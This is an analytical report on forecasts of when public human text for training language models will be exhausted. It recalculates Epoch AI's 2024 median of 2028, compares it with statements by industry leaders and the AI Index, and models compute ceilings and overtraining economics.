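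An extrapolation like this is good evidence that a trend cannot last, since even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of high-quality text would have moved the projected date by only about five years. But it doesn't establish which text developers will accept. To judge how much a shortage would matter, the researchers used scaling laws, which they read as implying that about half the improvement in language models over the previous four years had come from more data. They concluded that progress would slow if datasets stopped growing, unless something else made up for it.

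In a reply to a reader of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, an Epoch AI staff member described a "soft consensus" among the staff that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, because model-generated text and more efficient learning would make up for a shortage of human text. The staff member added that this view was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

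## The 2024 projection by Epoch AI and why its date is later

In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues published a new forecast, with a median exhaustion date of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), presented that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gave the same range. The forecast has few inputs, so a reader can recalculate its median by hand and work out how many years each input moves the date.

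### Counting the text on the indexed web

For their 2022 forecast, the researchers had combined five rough models of general text whose results spanned three orders of magnitude. This time Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and multiplied a few quantities:

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

S is the stock of tokens in year y, N is the number of pages in 2024, B is the number of bytes of plain text on an average page, T is the number of tokens per byte, and g is the yearly growth of the stock. One byte stores one ordinary English letter.

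The number of pages is the hardest of these to estimate. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the researchers inferred it from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues described in 2016. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, using word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

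That interval reflects how much the estimates from the 100 words vary, so it would not reveal an error that affects all of them alike. The counts may contain such an error, because the researchers took them from Google's interface for programmers, and Google's ordinary results page shows counts only about half as large for the same words. The researchers also expected the size of Google's index to match that of the whole indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5.

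Epoch AI estimated the amount of text per page from Common Crawl, where the average page had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. It settled on 7,000 bytes per page and assumed 4 bytes per token, with a range of 2 to 5. GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, averages 4.4 characters per token on English web pages but only about 2 on Chinese poetry.

The central values give 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from simulations that drew each input from a range, and the lopsided range for bytes per token probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. Using the 2021 page size of 8,200 bytes would also give 510 trillion. The same arithmetic for Common Crawl alone, which has 75 billion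 distinct web addresses, gives 130 trillion tokens.

The total covers every language. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one observatory of online languages put the English share of the web at only 20% in 2023. If Common Crawl is skewed towards English to that extent, the true stock could be 2.25 times larger.

Evidence on the web's growth was contradictory. Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people kept adding pages. Between 2% and 16% of links break each year, which may offset much of the new material. Google may also be holding its index to a fixed size, or the method may miss growth outside the West. The researchers allowed for growth of between 0% and 10% a year.

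Epoch AI compared its estimate of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web with one based on the number of internet users. It estimated that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, scaled this to the number of users in other years and added the years together. This gave a total of 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. Because the total includes text on closed platforms, it serves as an upper bound on the indexed web and can't confirm the 510 trillion estimate.

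The platform statistics used for checks like this are rough. To estimate the text that search engines don't reach, the researchers divided the number of tokens on each of several platforms by its share of web traffic. This gives a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's figures, but 140 trillion using Reddit's, which they included as a sanity check. The estimate for messaging apps also mistakenly counts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the message has about 7, so the estimated stock of private messages should be more than 50% larger. This doesn't affect the 2028 date, because that projection excludes private messages.

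### Two adjustments that nearly cancel

Most raw web text is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues cited experiments in which models did better when trained on filtered pages, and were 95% certain that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the remaining amount by 3 to 5, because other experiments had found that models keep improving when trained on the same text again.

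On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first range is 20% and the middle of the second is about 3.9. Applied to the raw stock, they give

510 trillion × 0.20 ≈ 102 trillion distinct tokens

102 trillion × 3.9 ≈ 395 trillion effective tokens.

Together, the adjustments for quality and repetition multiply the raw stock by less than 0.8. Ignoring both would have moved the projected date less than four months later. This near-cancellation depends on using the central values. The effective stock ranges from 150 trillion tokens at the low end of both adjustments to about 1,000 trillion at the high end.

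A training run that reached the limit would make several passes over a dataset of only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, about seven times the size of Llama 3's. If models gained nothing from repeated data, the stock would run out about a year and a half earlier.

The summary on Epoch AI's website puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, while the two curves in the paper's chart cross at about 400 trillion. Growth in the stock may account for some of the difference, since 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 365 trillion by 2028 at 5% a year. Using 400 trillion instead of 300 trillion changes the date by only four months.

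### Two demand curves in equal parts

To measure past growth, Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 language models from papers dated 2010 to 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their dataset sizes. Datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year, or by 0.38 orders of magnitude (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48).

The projection starts at 10 trillion tokens, a round figure for the largest datasets of the time. Databricks had reported 12 trillion for its DBRX model and Meta 15 trillion for Llama 3. OpenAI and Google had not disclosed the datasets of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but estimates of the compute used to train those models implied about 13 trillion tokens each, assuming Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. As in 2022, the projection's growth rate is based on notable models of all sizes, and its starting point on the largest.

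If the trend continued, datasets would pass a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade. The researchers doubted that compute could grow fast enough, given the limits on chip production, electricity and money. Their second projection therefore starts from Epoch AI's 2022 forecast of training compute and converts it to an amount of text with the square-root rule, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

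The 2022 paper had kept its two projections apart. The 2024 paper merges them into one:

F = ½ × (F from past growth + F from compute)

Here F is the probability that the largest dataset in a given year is below a given size. In effect, half the simulated futures follow past growth and half are based on compute. The researchers found the historical trend simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about compute, and thought a mixture represented their uncertainty well. They chose the equal weights by judgement, and there is no reason in the data to prefer them to, say, one third and two thirds.

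### Reproducing the median by hand

The historical trend alone is enough to recover the published median. Demand has to grow from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion, a factor of 40, so

t = log₁₀(40) / 0.38 = 1.60 / 0.38 ≈ 4.2 years.

Counting from the start of 2024, this gives early 2028. A stock of 300 trillion gives 3.9 years, or the end of 2027.

The same reasoning converts any change in the inputs into time. If the stock is larger than assumed by a factor F, the date moves later by

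log₁₀(F) / 0.38 years,

and if demand is larger by that factor, the date moves earlier by the same amount.

| Change in stock or demand | Shift in the date |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 years |
| 2 times | 0.8 years (nine and a half months) |
| 3 times | 1.3 years |
| 5 times | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.6 years |
| 100 times | 5.3 years |

In the earlier examples, doubling the supply of text delayed exhaustion by a full year because demand doubled annually, in line with fourfold annual growth in compute. Past datasets grew faster than that, and at their growth rate doubling the supply would delay exhaustion by less than a year.

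The rule agrees fairly well with variants that the researchers simulated. Under the rule, training at five times the compute-optimal ratio brings the date forward by 11 months, compared with the one year they reported. Adding closed platforms and messaging apps delays the date by 15 months under the rule, compared with their year and a half.

The rule is less reliable in some other uses. The growth rate of demand is uncertain, and a doubling delays exhaustion by seven and a half months at 0.48 orders of magnitude a year but by more than 13 months at 0.27. The rule also ignores growth in the stock. If the stock grows 5% a year, a doubling adds ten months, and the wait for exhaustion lengthens from 4.2 years to 4.5. Demand may also not keep growing at the same rate. The compute projection slows after about 2030, so extra text would last longer in the 2030s than the table implies. The table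 can't show the effect of a change in the growth rate, because that would lengthen or shorten the whole wait.

### Why 2024 became 2028

None of the four-year delay came from finding more text. The central estimate of raw text actually fell by about half.

| | 2022 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 741 trillion words (about 990 trillion tokens) | 510 trillion tokens |
| Usable text, before repetition | 9 trillion words (about 12 trillion tokens) | about 100 trillion tokens |
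| Gain from repetition | none | 3 to 5 times |
| Largest dataset | 2 trillion words (about 2.7 trillion tokens) | about 10 trillion tokens |
| Growth of datasets | 0.23 orders of magnitude a year | 0.38 orders of magnitude a year |
| Median date | 2024 | 2028 |

The estimate of raw text fell partly because of a change in method, since the 2022 figure blended in two speculative models with very high estimates. The estimate for the indexed web alone rose from about 295 trillion tokens to 510 trillion, well within the old margin of error, and the estimate for Common Crawl barely changed.

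The main change was in the share of text the researchers counted. In 2022, their high-quality stock was about 1% of the raw stock. In 2024, they counted 20% of the raw stock, then multiplied that amount to account for training on the same text more than once.

In Epoch AI's summary, Villalobos and colleagues attribute a fivefold increase in the estimated stock to the finding that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated text, and a further two- to fivefold increase to repeated passes over the same data. They round the old stock to 10 trillion tokens, so these factors give 100 trillion to 250 trillion, less than the 300 trillion they report. The summary also gives a wider range for repetition than the paper does. By the paper's central values, filtering multiplied the stock by eight to ten and repetition by almost four. By the conversion above, filtering delays the date by about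 two and a half years and repetition by about one and a half, which together account for the whole delay.

Llama 3's training dataset was already larger than Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the stock of text when the 2024 paper came out, so by that estimate the text had been used up.

Faster growth in demand moved the projected date earlier. At the rate of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year used in the 2022 projection, demand would take seven years to grow by a factor of 40, instead of 4.2, and the new stock would have lasted until about 2031. The newer rate may be higher partly because its trend line starts in 2010, while the older one went back to 1990. The researchers already suspected in 2022 that growth had sped up after 2014.

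The effect of demand is easier to see in the forecasts for general text, which Villalobos and colleagues had expected to run out in 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection. If datasets grew from 10 trillion tokens at the newer rate, even the 2022 paper's entire raw stock, unfiltered and used only once, would run out in about 2029. Most commentary on the revision discussed only the later date for high-quality text and left out this earlier date for general text.

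### Which inputs matter most

The conversion can also rank the assumptions by how much they move the date. For each input below, the last column shows the gap between the dates produced by the two ends of Villalobos and colleagues' range, with every other input at its central value.

| Input | Range | Spread in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stock of tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion | 3.2 years |
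| Growth of datasets, orders of magnitude a year | 0.27 to 0.48 | 2.6 years |
| Share of text worth keeping | 10% to 40% | 1.6 years |
| Gain from repetition | 3 to 5 times | 0.6 years |
| Growth of the stock | 0% to 10% a year | 0.5 years |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the raw stock comes from the number of web pages, which by itself would spread the exhaustion date over 2.8 years. Bytes per token account for one year of spread and page length for about four months. If Google's index understates the indexed web by a factor of 2 to 5, exhaustion comes one to two years later still. Starting the projection from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion makes the date about half a year earlier.

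If the errors are independent, the ranges in the table combine to a 95% interval about four and a half years wide. The corresponding 80% interval is about three years wide, while the published one is six. The projection from compute probably accounts for much of the difference. On the median path that Epoch AI published in 2022, compute-optimal datasets reach 395 trillion tokens in 2030, two years later than on the historical trend. Villalobos and colleagues describe the two projections as closely matched until about 2030, so they may have updated that path. With the 2022 medians, however, the choice between the two projections matters more than the choice of quality filter.

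The ranking would have looked very different two years earlier. Filtering and repetition account for the projected date's entire move from 2024 to 2028, yet they come third and fourth in the table because the researchers gave them fairly narrow ranges once they had adopted them. Those ranges reflect the researchers' confidence in a few experiments. They leave little room for the researchers to change their minds again about what counts as usable text, although the previous change had multiplied the estimated stock by about 30.

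### Epoch AI's later statements

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, still estimates the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects that on current trends the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain their models. The report does not give a new median date for when the text will run out.

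The growth rate is higher, at 2.7 times a year instead of 2.4. If datasets had grown at that rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 400 trillion in 3.7 years, half a year sooner than in the original calculation. The report also puts growth in training compute at four to five times a year, which under the square-root rule requires only 2 to 2.2 times as much text each year. Growth of 2.7 times would mean that developers were overtraining more each year. If datasets grew at the compute-optimal rate instead, the date would move to late 2028 or 2029.

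Epoch AI also saw reasons for datasets of human text to grow more slowly. Developers were moving compute into reasoning training, which means training a model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. By one estimate, DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers for its R1 model, and the process generated trillions of tokens. The 2024 projection did not model this shift, which allows spending on compute to keep rising without a matching rise in demand for web text.

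The larger revision concerned images, audio and video. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that the world's images were equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that neither would change the forecast much. The video estimate looks too low by a factor of three. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year. At the paper's rate of 30 tokens per second, ten years of uploads come to about 300 trillion tokens, compared with the paper's figure of 100 trillion. Dividing 300 trillion by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video.

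A year later Epoch AI suggested that non-text data such as images and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. By the conversion, a tenfold increase adds 2.6 years, which would move the 2028 median to late 2030. This assumes that a token of video improves a model as much as a token of text. Epoch AI noted that models were arguably weaker outside text, since they still performed worse than humans on image questions that were simpler than the questions in text-only tests.

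The most recent median date that Epoch AI has published appears to be 2028. None of the ten newest entries in *Data Insights*, its series of short analyses, revises the forecast. Those entries date from 16 September to 18 November 2026.

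## Dates given by company leaders, independent analysts and official reports

Epoch AI has to work from public figures, while company leaders know how much text their own models trained on. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models. Remarks by insiders could therefore contain information that no published forecast has, but most give no token count and some give no year.

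### Amodei's 10% and Altman's plan

The best-known probability is 10%, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) describe it as the chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data, and credit the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The original source is probably the 21 July 2023 episode of Roose and Newton's New York Times podcast, *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety*.

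In this form, the 10% estimate of stagnation has no deadline, so there is no date at which anyone could say that stagnation had been avoided. The estimate is also about a consequence of running out of text, like the 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 from Epoch AI's 2022 staff poll. The two numbers don't conflict, because a slowdown is milder than stagnation.

A few weeks later, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what might stop scaling before models reached human level. Amodei named shortages of data and compute as practical possibilities, but said he wouldn't bet on either. He said that, viewed "very naively", the field wasn't far from running out of data. He guessed that this would not be a blocker, because there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but he declined to go into details. He may well have been drawing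 on knowledge that outsiders lacked and so couldn't check.

No one updated the 10% estimate, but in July 2024 BigDATAwire's *Are We Running Out of Training Data for GenAI?* still presented it as recent. The article illustrated it with a passage from the Patel interview, which was almost a year old and contains no percentage.

In a July 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years at 20% or 25%. This is higher than his earlier 10% but isn't an update of it, since models could stop improving for many reasons besides a shortage of text. When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That fits his 2023 guess but is little evidence about the supply of human text, because models can keep improving on other inputs.

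Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no year but told the entrepreneur Patrick Collison that the "naïve plan" of scaling up on internet tokens "will run out", according to BigDATAwire. He said OpenAI had a different plan, and thought developers would be all right once models could write good synthetic data (model-generated training text). OpenAI needed investors to believe in further scaling, so his reassurance is weaker evidence than his admission about internet text.

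Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 that OpenAI said its models generated 100 billion words a day. That comes to about 36 trillion words a year, three times the size of Llama 3's dataset. The daily total doesn't measure how much of that text was worth training on.

### Sutskever's "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 that compute was growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining in its present form would end.

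Reports differ on what Sutskever said about the supply of training data. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying "now we've run out". Low (2024), reposting a news report, quotes him as saying "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". The first wording suggests that training has already used the whole stock, and the second only that the stock has stopped growing. The second reading is more likely, because Low also reports that Sutskever thought existing data could take AI further. On that reading he was roughly right, because Epoch AI puts growth in the stock at 0% to 10% a year, while training compute grows about fourfold.

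He didn't give an amount of text or say whose datasets he meant. The Decoder suggested that he was probably thinking of the knowledge that models can extract from data. That would be a claim about diminishing returns, which can't be tested by counting tokens.

Sutskever had already told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a big deal because he was perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. His change of mind deserves some weight, but by then he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival laboratory that stood to benefit if investors came to doubt that the largest training budgets would win. His direct knowledge of OpenAI's datasets also dated from before he left.

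### Musk's "last year"

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in an interview streamed on X on 8 January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (Nairametrics, 2025) quotes him at greater length, and there he describes the exhausted data as "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos".

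Taken literally, Musk's claim is almost certainly false for text, even without counting the videos. Outsiders can test it without seeing any secret dataset, because they can estimate training compute from a developer's hardware. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the leading models of the time, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a single pass over the 500 trillion or so tokens of the indexed web would allow a model of only about 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. A compute-optimal model trained on all that text would need more than 1,000 times Gemini Ultra's compute.

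Musk may have meant that developers had used all the text they considered worth using, and Epoch AI's median forecasts from 2022 did have high-quality text running out in 2024. The matching dates are poor evidence for his claim or Epoch's forecast, because Musk described a vastly larger body of material. He also owned X, whose users' posts would become more valuable to developers if other human text were scarce.

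### Objections to counting text

Some researchers thought the forecasts left out most of the world's data. In a February 2024 talk quoted by Nature, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a modern language model, but that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight. He concluded that training on language alone would never produce human-level AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said in May 2024 that people worried about running out were overlooking untapped information in health care, education and the environment. Pablo Villalobos was "not very hopeful" that such specialised data would help language models much.

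These replies do not dispute the dates forecast for text running out. LeCun in particular could accept an early date and still consider it irrelevant, since he expected text to be insufficient anyway. In the same article, Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the possibility that models that had read most of the internet might now improve through self-reflection, without more data.

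Shayne Longpre, who leads an initiative that audits training datasets, told Nature that limited access to text was probably already starting to create a bottleneck. Website owners were restricting crawlers and publishers were suing developers, so accessible text could run short years before any training run had used all public text. Villalobos said of the companies, "I don't think anyone is panicking," or at least nobody was e-mailing him about it.

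Epoch AI's researchers also gave journalists higher growth rates for training data than the 2.4 times a year used in their 2024 paper. Jaime Sevilla told Quach in April 2024 that training data was increasing by 200% a year, or tripling. Villalobos told Nature that it had grown a hundredfold since 2020, or about 3.2 times a year. If a dataset of 10 trillion tokens tripled each year, it would reach the paper's effective stock of 400 trillion in spring 2027, almost a year before the published median. The higher rates may describe only the largest datasets.

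According to the same article, the internet contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text in total, and datasets will match the stock of public text around 2028. The 2028 date is for the effective stock, not the 3,100 trillion total, which includes closed platforms. At the paper's growth rate, demand would reach that total only in mid-2030.

### A "data wall" around 2029

In August 2024, two months after its second paper, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a broader study of what might limit training. The study takes its estimate of the indexed web from the earlier paper, so it adds no independent evidence about the stock of text. It uses a simpler method to forecast when the text will run out, and gives a later year.

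The largest known datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 30 times as many, or 500 trillion. If training data grows with the square root of compute, a run on 30 times the data needs 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, training would reach that level in 4.9 years and hit the "data wall" in mid-2029.

This calculation applies no quality filter and counts no gain from repeated passes. Those two adjustments nearly cancelled in the June paper, so omitting them can't explain the later date. Slower growth in demand can explain it. The calculation assumes that demand doubles each year, but if it grew 2.4 times a year, as in the paper, the thirtyfold increase would take 3.9 years and end in mid-2028.

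Epoch AI also gives lower and higher estimates of the stock. The years below are based on the assumption that demand doubles every year from 15 trillion tokens in August 2024.

| Data counted | Tokens | Year in which one run needs it all |
|---|---|---|
| Existing collections such as Common Crawl | 100 trillion | 2027 |
| Indexed web | 500 trillion | 2029 |
| Indexed web and private text | 3,000 trillion | 2032 |
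| Text, images, video and audio, low estimate | 400 trillion | 2029 |
| Text, images, video and audio, high estimate | 20,000 trillion | 2035 |

The estimates for all media are adjusted for quality and repetition, so the low estimate can be smaller than the figure for the indexed web alone. The high estimate starts from 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. Epoch AI doubles this total to allow for growth by 2030, discards 80% as low quality, and multiplies the rest by ten to count ten training passes. Giving every pass full value is generous, since the June paper capped the gain from repetition at a factor of five. With that cap, the high estimate is halved and its date moves a year earlier.

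The central estimates for images and video are also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, at 22 tokens per image or second, for a total of 440 trillion tokens. Two months earlier, its researchers had estimated 1,650 trillion for the same two media. Epoch AI also said that adding images and video would allow training runs ten times larger. That would be about right if each supplied as many tokens as text. But at 440 trillion tokens, the two together supply slightly fewer than text, which would allow runs about 3.5 times larger.

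Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the total supply of text much, though it could affect books and news most. It left synthetic data out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed, but it suggested that good synthetic text might roughly double the compute needed for a given model. Chips looked less restrictive than human text, since the median projection of chip supply would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about eleven times what the indexed web could support.

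### How the AI Index carried the dates

Many readers learned of Epoch AI's forecasts from Stanford's AI Index, whose 2024 edition reprinted the 2022 results in April 2024. One of the table's two medians for high-quality text was 2024.1, or early February, which had already passed. The table credits "Epoch, 2023", although the paper came out in October 2022. In the accompanying text, Stanford HAI wrote that developers could exhaust general text "within two decades", a loose summary of medians eight and sixteen years away.

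Alongside these projections, the Index quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a member of the Index's steering committee. He had observed that models trained on "meaningful percentages" of all the data that had ever existed on the internet. Clark is in a position to know, but the phrase could cover almost any amount. For scale, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about 3% of the indexed web.

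Sevilla told Quach in the week the Index appeared that Epoch AI was already revising its forecast. The new median came out in June, which may have been too late for the Index to include it. Still, an annual report can keep an estimate in use after the forecasters have revised it.

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition is more careful. It reports that leading researchers have publicly claimed that high-quality human text and web data are exhausted, then cites "one set of projections" from Epoch AI that puts depletion between 2026 and 2032 "under certain assumptions". The passage omits the 2028 median and the 80% probability attached to the range. It also doesn't explain how text that is already exhausted could run out as late as 2032. Most likely, the researchers and Epoch AI mean different stocks of text, since Epoch AI's range applies to the effective stock and the researchers who claim "peak data"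 don't specify one.

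## Token demand and the largest training run the stock allows

Company leaders rarely say how much text their models need, but outsiders can estimate it from a run's compute with the square-root rule. If a run trains on D tokens, with r tokens for each parameter, its compute is

C = 6D² / r.

Forecasters can use this formula to find how much text a given compute budget requires, or the largest run a given stock of text can supply. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, for example, requires about 41 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the effective stock will be about 400 trillion tokens in the year the curves cross. With D equal to that whole stock and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest possible run is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

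| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining factor | Parameters | Largest run on 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | 5 | 4 trillion | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 200 | 10 | 2 trillion | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A smaller model uses less compute per token, so it exhausts the same stock of text in a smaller training run. Training at 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters therefore cuts the compute of the largest run the stock allows by a factor of 100, although it raises the text needed for a given compute budget by only a factor of 10.

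The 2024 paper gives a ceiling of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for fivefold overtraining, but the formula gives 10²⁸ for a stock of 400 trillion tokens. The paper doesn't show its calculation. At 100 tokens per parameter, 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to about 316 trillion tokens. Overtraining brings the date forward by a year, but at 5% annual growth the stock would still be about 380 trillion tokens. More likely, the researchers used the 300 trillion tokens from their summary for this ceiling, which gives 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the 400 trillion from their chart for the ceiling without overtraining. The published ceilings differ by a factor of eight, but for the same stock, fivefold overtraining reduces the largest possible run by a factor of five.

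### When compute would reach the ceiling

The largest published compute estimate for a single model appears to be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about a hundredth of the compute-optimal ceiling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 * (2025) puts growth in the compute of the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap closes in

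log(100) / log(5) ≈ 2.9 years,

or around spring 2028. This matches Epoch AI's median without using any trend in dataset sizes, though it relies on the same estimate of the stock.

The match depends on compute continuing to grow fivefold each year, and several of Epoch AI's own findings suggest slower growth. Part of the past increase came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI found had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027 and argues that longer ones would not make economic sense. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. Bigger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts.

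The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The largest training run can grow faster than that for a while, but only by using an increasing share of the world's chips.

| Tokens per parameter | Ceiling reached if compute grows 5 times a year | If it grows 2.5 times a year |
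|---|---|---|
| 20 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 100 | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 200 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| 2,000 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |

Funding may limit training runs at about the same size as the supply of text does. In his spring 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov calculated that a $140 billion training system could be ready in 2028 and train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the compute-optimal ceiling. He considered that cost borderline plausible. Once spending stops rising, he expects compute to grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If spending levelled off when systems could reach half the ceiling, reaching the full ceiling would take another two years.

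### Why developers overtrain

A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token. A smaller model therefore saves computation on every token it generates, whereas the developer does the extra training only once.

Under Chinchilla's corrected loss formula, a model trained at 100 tokens per parameter can match Chinchilla's loss with about half as many parameters, using 29% more training compute. Because the smaller model needs less compute to generate each token, it makes up the difference after generating about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than twice the number Chinchilla was trained on. At the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI reported in 2024, a developer would reach that total in under three weeks. Overtraining is harder to justify at 2,000 tokens per parameter, where matching Chinchilla's loss takes about six times the training compute for a model a quarter of the size.

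Heavy use strengthens the case for small models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for generated tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

For their 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer that divides a compute budget C₀ between training and serving customers. It chooses the number of parameters N, the training tokens D and the price P of a generated token to maximise its profit:

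profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND, with 6ND + 2NI = C₀.

I is the number of tokens that customers buy. Each one earns the price minus its running cost of 2N, and training costs 6ND. Demand follows

I = I₀ × L^(−q) × P^(−h),

where I₀ sets the size of the market and L is the part of the model's loss that more parameters or text could remove. The exponent q measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h how strongly they respond to price. (The paper calls the first exponent r, which here stands for tokens per parameter.) The researchers considered values of q of about 7 or more, since below that extra training compute would not raise profits. They tried values of h above 1, where a price cut brings in more revenue.

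| q | h | Most profitable policy | Stock fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to compute-optimal | About 2030 |
| 7 | 2 | Overtraining by about 5 times | 2027 |
| 10 | 2.4 | Overtraining that rises with compute, about 100 times at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2025 |

Price sensitivity makes so much difference because running costs depend on model size. With this kind of demand, a monopolist maximizes its profit from serving customers by charging h/(h − 1) times its running cost, so a model half the size sells at half the price. If quality stayed the same, that profit would rise by 7% at h = 1.1, double at h = 2 and rise to 2.6 times as much at h = 2.4.

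The dates in the table come only from the compute-based projection and leave out the historical trend, which makes up half of the 2028 forecast. Epoch AI's dates for the three policies range from 2025 to 2030. If compute grows fivefold a year, overtraining by a factor of 5 brings exhaustion forward from 2028 by one year, and overtraining by a factor of 100 brings it forward by 2.9 years, which gives dates similar to those in the table.

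The researchers chose the exponents to illustrate possible policies and did not estimate them from sales. The model also assumes a single seller and ignores the cost of gathering text. Its most useful result is that either compute or text can run out first. In the paper's example, the budgets are 10²⁷ FLOP and 100 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training would use only 58 trillion tokens, so compute is the limit. Training with five times as many tokens per parameter would need 129 trillion, which exceeds the text budget. Text becomes the limit above 60 tokens per parameter, only three times the compute-optimal ratio.

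Meta heavily overtrained its smaller Llama 3 models, but not its largest. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. The 8-billion-parameter version was overtrained by almost 100 times. Epoch AI lists only about 39 tokens per parameter for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, and Nesov notes that Meta's own experiments put the optimum for a model of that size at about 40. Villalobos and colleagues had observed that models near the compute frontier tend to be less overtrained because overtraining them costs so much.

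The 2025 date is hard to take as a forecast for frontier models. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would have needed all 400 trillion effective tokens. The largest dataset Nesov mentions from spring 2025 had 40 trillion. Overtraining by a factor of 2 or 5 seems closer to what developers of very large models might do.

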